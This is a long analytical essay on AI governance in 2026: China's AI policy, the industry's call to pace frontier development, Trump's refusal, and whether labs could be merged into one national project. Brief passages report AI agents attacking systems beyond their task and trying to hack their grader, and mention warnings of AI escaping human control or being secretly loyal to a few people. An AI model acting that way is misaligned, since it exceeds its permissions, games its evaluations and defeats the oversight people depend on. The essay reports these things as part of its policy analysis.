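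Xi's main policy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through the economy. The government's August 2025 plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no date for building general AI. In November 2026 the NDRC promised more detailed plans for major industries, according to Securities Times' *NDRC: Improve the "AI Plus" Policy System* (2026). Xi has even complained of too much enthusiasm, asking in July 2025 whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

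Shih thinks Xi wants to beat the United States in technology, though it is unclear how well Xi understands the details. Shih also thinks the party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, could use AI to take power from it. He points to a January 2025 speech at Davos in which Ding argued that China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes were.

The fear of AI is partly about the machines themselves but largely about politics. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in September 2026. The first was a threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen was worried about enemies using AI to spread rumours cheaply. A leader with this worry would want censorship and a way to shut AI systems down,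 but not necessarily slower research.

Officials have recently shown more concern about AI that people cannot control. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Most of the speech was about growth, open cooperation and help for poorer countries. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an official safety framework that warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. But it also reports that Beijing dismissed some recent Western warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back.

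On 16 November, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

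The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gives much more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls. The essay recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It doesn't call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay is good evidence that the party now allows discussion of extinction in its own journal, but weak evidence that Xi has changed his priorities.

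The government's legislative plans also combine safety with growth. China still has no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised to speed up work on one, with safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. Zhou Yifei (2026), in *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs*, reports that developers would have to manage risks more actively, disclose them promptly, and report incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods, lower compliance costs, and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under looser rules. He announced no limit on training or on how capable a model may become.

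This suggests that Xi wants AI that is useful, made in China and obedient to the party. A successor would probably keep many of these priorities. Dylan Patel argues that American sanctions did more than anything else to convince China that it needed its own chip industry, and any plausible successor would face the same sanctions. Xi's concentration of power is more unusual than his priorities. If he became convinced that superintelligence was close, he could change course without first persuading six equals, as an earlier general secretary might have had to.

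### What the companies decide

For now, companies decide which models to build. Zhou Li gives the sizes of three leading Chinese models as of summer 2026. Each uses only a small part of its parameters at a time, which makes it cheaper to train and run.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
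| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 743 billion | 40 billion |

Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All three companies published their models' weights. Alibaba's Qwen models, many of them also open, have had more than 600 million downloads. Over the past year, Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones, according to ifeng's *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026).

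These companies compete fiercely. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips, expects AI to match him at his job within a year. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he says he continues anyway because other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed down. No single company can change this, but Xi could by ordering every company to slow down.

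The companies may also have higher ambitions than the government. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted that neither China's government nor its laboratories were "AGI-pilled". By November 2026, jacquesthibs thought that the companies had started to take AGI seriously, though not superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An intelligence explosion in China could therefore start at a company pursuing its own research plan, before Xi had decided that he wanted it to happen.

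Xi has even less control over how much compute China has. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China had about 15 per cent. On those figures, pooling China's compute in a single project could still matter a lot. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have 15 per cent, the same as the Chinese project.

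China's share of new compute is smaller, though. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's chips would provide only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Imports can add to this, particularly now that Trump has agreed to let China buy the H200. But a Chinese project running mostly on domestic chips would soon fall behind one large American company. Xi can decide who gets China's chips this year, but increasing the supply will take many years of work on machines like the Shenzhen prototype.

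### The limits of command

Xi has shown that he can stop commercial activity. In November 2020, regulators halted the $34 billion stock-market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, the government banned companies from tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects for profit, which wiped out most of a large industry. Xi could probably pause large training runs at Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek within weeks, because such companies are few and well known and need a lot of chips and electricity. No US president has comparable power over American laboratories.

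It is harder to order a breakthrough. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, officials encouraged the company, one of China's best laboratories, to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the country's best chip company, instead of Nvidia. In August, the Financial Times reported that the training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, which delayed the model and led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia chips for training.

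An autocrat also depends on what subordinates choose to report. China's worst example is the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. Local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain that peasants needed to survive. Technology projects have failed in the same way on a smaller scale. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, won local government support for a 128-billion-yuan chip factory despite having no real experience of making chips, and collapsed without producing any commercially. Fear can make misreporting worse, as it did in Iraq's nuclear programme.

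Shih's account suggests that Xi is vulnerable to this, but not isolated. Nobody in the small groups will argue with him once he has stated a view. But experts have many ways to send information upwards, and Shih has spoken to people who lectured the Politburo and had to answer unscripted questions. Shih blames China's worst policies less on ignorance than on the party's refusal to give up power, even when it knows that growth or public health will suffer. In AI, that instinct might lead Xi to choose a loyal manager over a talented one, or to break up a successful laboratory that had become too independent.

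Commercial competition gives Xi some protection from false reports. When Moonshot publishes a model, foreign testers rank it within days and anyone with enough hardware can try it, so an official can't easily pass off a poor model as one of the world's best. Outsiders couldn't test a secret project near the Three Gorges this way, so Xi would learn about its progress mainly from the people running it, who would have good reasons to hide bad news.

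## Who decides the pace of development

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies said the technology was advancing too fast and asked the government to help them slow it down, but Trump refused. It is usually hard to tell whether a president affects the pace of AI, because presidents and companies both want to go fast. This time they disagreed in public, so we can at least ask what the refusal changed.

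### The July letter and the September call

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, counted 1,134 signatories. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, wrote that they included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories feared that AI systems doing AI research might soon improve faster than people could understand or control them.

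In the letter, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, since nobody has them yet. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They turned to the government because competition makes it very hard for any one company or country to slow down alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons why the companies now had to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

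The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

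Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second needed government help because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver. None of this required companies to stop training models. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two to make models safer before AI reached critical levels of capability.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, thought the risks were overblown.

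### Trump's refusal

Trump responded on 13 September by downplaying the need to check AI development, mainly because of competition with China. He said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he also expected winning to help with the risks. He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things he said would not happen.

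The next day he called the warnings a hoax and asked when the leaders of any industry had wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), he also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This amounts to claiming that one leader can determine how AI turns out.

Trump's allies were suspicious of the companies' motives too. Vance said so many AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He also told the companies that if their unreleased models were scary enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

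### The summit with Xi

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks later. Late on 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which covers AI in general, and would open a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

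Neither leader agreed to slow development. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what would count as an incident.

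China's commerce ministry said that the two governments had already held a first dialogue on AI during the trade negotiations just before the summit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

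It is unclear whether the talks took place as planned. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described them as due. By then, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The text leaves open turning these steps into law "over time", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

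The accord has no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

Meta wrote most of the AI accord, even though the accord was meant to restrain it. Trump supplied the occasion and some of the pressure. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the state dinner for Xi. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support for it.

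The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility". On the same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI act more independently.

### Amodei's November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful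 AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. According to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), it will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on its successor, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

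### Why a company might want a rule

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. They do fairly well if both slow down, because they avoid a disaster. But a company that races while the other slows down takes the market.

| Company A | Company B | Payoffs without a rule (A, B) | Payoffs if racing costs a penalty of 3 (A, B) |
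|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Slows | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Races | Slows | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

Without a rule, company A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. With the penalty, slowing down becomes the better choice in either case, so neither company races or pays the penalty.

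The companies all want to move from the bottom row to the top one, but none can do it alone. A government that can bind every company therefore has something like a deciding vote.

In this example, the penalty must exceed 2 to make slowing each company's best choice whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, slowing would be the best choice only if the rival also slowed, so each company would have to trust the other. If companies expect evaluators to detect only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect. Amodei's evaluators and his speed limit therefore depend on each other. The September accord provides for auditors but sets the penalty at zero, so on these numbers both companies would still race.

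Sacks's reply in effect denies that the payoffs look like this. He told the companies they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a really damaging cyberattack. If the expected cost of lawsuits is above 2, it works like the penalty, and each company should slow down without any new law. This could be right for an ordinary cyberattack. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei describes, liability would cover only a fraction of the harm.

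Some real companies are ahead of others, so a rule that slows them all protects the leader. A company that is behind might prefer to keep racing while it could still win, rather than accept a slowdown that would keep it behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the race dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

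### Would the companies have slowed down?

A company risks little by calling for a slowdown if it expects the president to refuse. OpenAI's behaviour in particular gives some reason to doubt its sincerity. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

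Anthropic's delays are better evidence, because the company gave something up by waiting. They also fit the payoff table fairly well, since Anthropic will slow down a little on its own, but its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to impose on everyone. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, although we can infer little from one morning's trading on a short delay about how investors would react to a long one.

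Altman said the companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. So a company can slow down alone, but it will probably slow down less than it would if its rivals had to do the same.

With Trump's support, the companies that had backed Amodei would probably have agreed to something stronger than the accord. Trump could have helped without new legislation. The Defense Production Act lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow one gain some protection from antitrust suits. Trump's administration used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. He could have tried using it to slow AI research, though lawyers might dispute whether that counts as national defence.

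A voluntary deal would still have had gaps, and binding everyone would have required a law. Huang opposed such a deal, Zuckerberg preferred self-policing, and two of the largest technology companies stayed out of an accord that placed almost no burden on its signatories.

### Could Congress have acted without him?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

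Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a veto threat raises the number of votes a bill needs. In the House, the number rises from 218 to 290 if every member votes. The increase is smaller in the Senate, from 60 to 67, because most bills already need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

The Sanders-Casar bill was far short of either number. It also went much further than the companies wanted, since Amodei opposes a pause. A milder bill might have done better. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted to "slow down the pace of development", and Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails". But Johnson also repeated Trump's argument about losing the lead to China, and the House was in recess for the last part of September. With midterm elections approaching, few Republicans had much reason to defy a president of their own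 party. Trump's opposition probably mattered more because it discouraged Republicans from voting for a bill than because he could veto one.

Congress was also likely to act slowly whoever was president. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far more slowly than AI. Nothing that happened in the autumn of 2026 suggests otherwise, and even with the president's support, Congress might have passed a law in 2027 at the earliest.

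### Would another president have agreed?

If Vance had been president, his priorities would almost certainly not have changed the pace of development. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Harris is the more important comparison. In July 2023, the Biden White House persuaded seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, to promise outside testing of their models. That agreement also had no penalties. Three months later, Biden also required reports on the largest training runs. Harris would probably have started with a voluntary pact too and added some modest requirements afterwards. Leading Democrats were also pushing in that direction in 2026, with Barack Obama urging the party to campaign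 on a plan for AI safety.

It is much less likely that Harris, as president, would have accepted a large slowdown. Biden's administration tried hard to keep advanced chips from China, and she would have heard the same warnings about losing the lead.

### Trump's refusal or rivalry with China

There is a good case that Trump's refusal was decisive. The heads of most of the leading American laboratories had asked for a slowdown, so a president who agreed would not have had to force it on a hostile industry. By his own account, the United States was leading "by a lot", which gave it some time to spare. Xi came to Washington saying that AI must always remain under human control. A slowdown still needed a government willing to make the rules binding, but Trump turned the companies down within a day.

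The opposing argument is that rivalry with China would have led almost any president to make the same choice. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Even Amodei, who wanted a slowdown more than any other chief executive, warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. The payoff table also applies to two countries instead of two companies, except that no government above them can impose the penalty. How much time an American slowdown would gain if China carried on is a separate question.

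Rivalry with China convincingly explains why nobody in power seriously considered a long halt, but it explains less convincingly why Trump refused smaller measures. Compulsory outside audits would delay American companies very little, so a president more worried about safety could have demanded them without giving up much of the American lead. Trump also did not always put the race first, since he let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which narrows that lead.

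Trump's preferences therefore probably determined whether the companies faced any binding rules in late 2026, while rivalry limited how strict those rules could have been. Even a limited rule might have slowed development. Davidson and colleagues describe rounds of software improvement that would each take three months, or about four a year. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days after each round would cut that to between 2 and 2.4 a year, while Anthropic's 14 days would cut it only to 3.5. These figures overstate the effect, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. Congress would also have had to pass the rule, which was doubtful even with a president in favour.

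## Whether AI research can be run from one centre

A president who wanted to do more than regulate the laboratories could try to merge them. The proposals for a national project assume that the merged laboratory would stay productive. That depends on whether the state could obtain the compute, money, skilled people, unpublished know-how and new ideas that frontier research needs.

### Compute

Chips are the easiest of these to take, because they can't quit as staff can. A few companies own most of them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

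The frontier laboratories use much less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures their compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. These are rough estimates, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million of the perhaps 16 million operating worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a president who seized either company would mostly acquire rental contracts rather than chips.

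Anthropic and OpenAI are growing fastest. Dylan Patel says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of capacity and will end it with more than 5. He expects them to take about 30 per cent of the world's new capacity in 2026, 40 to 50 per cent in 2027, and enough in 2028 to control most of the usable total. They can outbid other customers because they earn more from each chip. A megawatt of capacity usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

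The forecast for 2028 is the weakest part. If the two companies took 45 per cent of new capacity that year as well, their share of the total could not exceed 45 per cent, however good the new chips were. To meet the forecast, they would need well over half of the year's supply. Dylan Patel thinks buying 70 to 80 per cent of it would raise their costs to between $25 million and $50 million a megawatt, and that regulation might cut the revenue they need to pay for it.

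Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the pair's share at only 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. In its simple illustration, their compute starts at 20 per cent of the world total and grows a third faster than that total, so it would pass half in 2029. On either view, a government that wants most of the world's frontier compute will soon have to deal with only two laboratories and the companies they rent from.

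### Money

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend about $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is more than three times what a project with Apollo's share of the economy would get.

Anthropic alone has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of it may never be spent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) found that nearly a quarter of a slightly earlier total was conditional or could be cancelled. The company had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

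A state could take that cash, but investors would have no reason to add to it once they no longer expected a profit. Congress would also have to find tens of billions of dollars in the first year to pay this one laboratory's bills, or let down the cloud companies that are building data centres for it. Partly for this reason, Harris and Harris wanted private investors to keep paying for capability. Wang (2025) argues more broadly in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* that states often have to work through partnerships with large technology companies because those companies control the infrastructure.

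### People and what they know

A government can seize chips much more easily than it can control researchers. It can offer researchers money or appeal to their patriotism, but it can't order them to have good ideas. They also know they have a lot of bargaining power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in and reinstated him within five days.

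A secret project would probably lose more people than an open one. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, host Jordan Schneider argued that a classified programme would struggle to attract foreign researchers, including the many from China. It would also split staff into compartments, while the leading laboratories do well because their researchers compare experiments freely. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, agreed that fully classified research would slow innovation. But he pointed out that companies already keep their work from one another, and thought the government could strengthen those protections without adding barriers inside the laboratories.

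Much of what the researchers know is unpublished. OpenAI has not released the architecture of its main models since GPT-4, and Heim joked that learning such things requires going to the right parties in San Francisco. A government with legal authority over a laboratory could quickly copy its code, experiment records and model weights, since the weights are just a very large file.

Knowledge gained through practice is harder to copy. The sociologist Harry Collins found in 1974 that no laboratory he studied had built a new type of laser from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Heim suspects that such knowledge matters less in AI than in chipmaking because AI is such a young field. He may be right about any single technique, but a laboratory also depends on people who remember which experiments failed and why.

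### Hayek, Polanyi and Bernal

A single project might produce fewer good ideas than several projects with the same people. The classic argument for this comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Each person knows a little about particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle, and most of this changes too fast for a planner to collect. Prices coordinate people's decisions instead. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without needing to know the cause.

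Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, applied similar reasoning to research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If one person directed everybody, the group could achieve little more than that person could think of.

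The physicist J. D. Bernal argued for planning research in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He described science as short of money, with companies hiding their results and laboratories unknowingly repeating each other's work. He wanted scientists to plan research as a whole, direct it towards human needs, and share papers through a central service. He did not think anyone could schedule a discovery, and he wanted the plan to be flexible.

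Frontier AI today has the faults that Bernal complained about. Several companies keep similar secrets and presumably repeat many of the same failed experiments. Polanyi's puzzle-solvers coordinated by watching one another's progress, but researchers at rival companies can't see one another's results. Inside each laboratory, managers decide who gets chips, so the prices Hayek favoured have little influence there either. A merger would therefore replace about five central plans with one and, for the first time, let all five groups see each other's results.

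But when five companies each have their own plan, one company's bad judgement need not hold back the whole field. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI then bet on making transformers much bigger, and Google had to catch up. If Google had been the only project, those bigger models might have come years later.

How laboratories use their chips also supports Hayek and Polanyi's position. Dylan Patel estimates that a laboratory has used about 50 per cent of its compute for research experiments, 10 per cent to develop the final model and 40 per cent to serve customers. Anthropic's main training run for Mythos used under 200 megawatts for about two months, although the company had gigawatts available. A planner could schedule such a run, but research experiments take about five times as much compute as developing the final model,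 and nobody knows in advance which ideas will work.

One centre can still try several ideas at once. The Manhattan Project developed several ways of enriching uranium and two kinds of bomb, because nobody knew which would succeed. A merged AI project could likewise keep competing teams, as long as its leader avoided the kind of interference that Hymans found so damaging to nuclear programmes. But a leader who merged the laboratories to stop them duplicating work would be under pressure to close the teams that looked redundant.

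### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether it would be a good idea for a government to merge every Western project, or close all but the leader, even if that worked. It tentatively concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, but warns that nobody should be confident either way.

A single project would end the race between American companies, which their chief executives complained about in September. Forethought replies that regulation could do much of this too, and that competition has some benefits, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and want to look more responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooled compute might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause before building superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response. A government that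 had justified the project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause it.

The effect on security is similarly uncertain. One project has fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies, but it might attract earlier and more determined attacks. It could also be harder to defend if it became very big. In a comment on an online copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one of its authors gives the example of a government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

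Forethought's main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have little need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have much weaker AI. Few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as building AI that is secretly loyal to a small group. The project's designers could require it to share access and submit to oversight, but it might ignore those rules once it was powerful enough.

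Readers challenged this analysis in the same comments. One compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AI systems. If each draw carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the risk of at least one disaster across five independent projects is about 23 per cent. A co-author of the essay replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that a single laboratory with a good solution could change what everyone else does. This is plausible while AI systems are weak enough for others to contain a bad one. The co-author conceded that the added risk could outweigh these benefits once AI is superhuman.

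The same reader argued that several projects are easier to steal from than one. Suppose a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from one central project, or a 33 per cent chance for each of three smaller ones. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. If all three laboratories have the same weakness, the figure is closer to 33 per cent, and the single project looks less secure than the three.

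The author later became more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. If Dylan Patel is right, the market is heading towards two anyway. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A president's choice of who oversees the research, and who else can use the models, may therefore matter more than the decision whether to merge the projects.

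### What a merger would involve

The government would first need legal control, which it could not get just by buying shares on the stock exchange. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the business can elect and remove a majority of the directors. DeepMind is part of Google, so the government would have to separate DeepMind's staff and chips from those that run search and advertising. Truman's experience with the steel mills suggests that a president would need Congress to pass a law, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

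Security clearances are another obstacle. The government has recently taken around eight months to process a typical top-secret clearance, and foreigners generally can't get one. A president could speed up clearances for a few hundred people or keep most of the work unclassified. The second option is quicker but gives up much of the security that was supposed to justify the project.

Engineers would then have to make the laboratories' systems work together. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute, and three quarters of that share is its own TPU chips, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Code that runs fast on one kind of chip may run badly on another. Engineers could probably solve this problem, since Anthropic already uses Amazon's Trainium chips as well as TPUs and Nvidia's chips. But the project would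 also have to choose between several sets of training software, data and test results, and each choice would leave some staff learning from scratch.

Some of those staff would leave. They might dislike military work, lose valuable shares, or have a former rival as their manager. Others might join because the project was for their country, as many scientists did in the Second World War.

AI laboratories can merge successfully. In April 2023, Google combined its two, Google Brain and DeepMind, and that December it launched Gemini, a model that competed with OpenAI's best. But the two laboratories already had the same owner, used the same chips and needed no clearances. A government merging companies that have competed for years would probably take longer.

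### The months lost and gained

The earlier formula for time saved can be used to compare these drawbacks with the gain from pooling compute. At the end of 2025, the five laboratories together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. The table uses two rates of progress. The first, fourfold a year, counts only growth in compute. The second, tenfold a year, is Aschenbrenner's estimate for compute and better algorithms combined.

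| Laboratories merged | Compute compared with the largest alone | Months saved, compute only | Months saved, tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, end of 2025 | 3.5 times | 11 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.7 times | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Two laboratories of equal size | 2 times | 6 | 3.6 |

The gain from a merger shrinks as the market becomes more concentrated. If two equal laboratories held all the frontier compute, combining them would save at most six months.

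Suppose, for illustration, that research runs at half speed for six months while lawyers, security officers and engineers work out the merger. That would lose three months of research. At the tenfold rate, a merger of all five laboratories would still come out 3.5 months ahead, but a merger of two equal laboratories would gain almost nothing.

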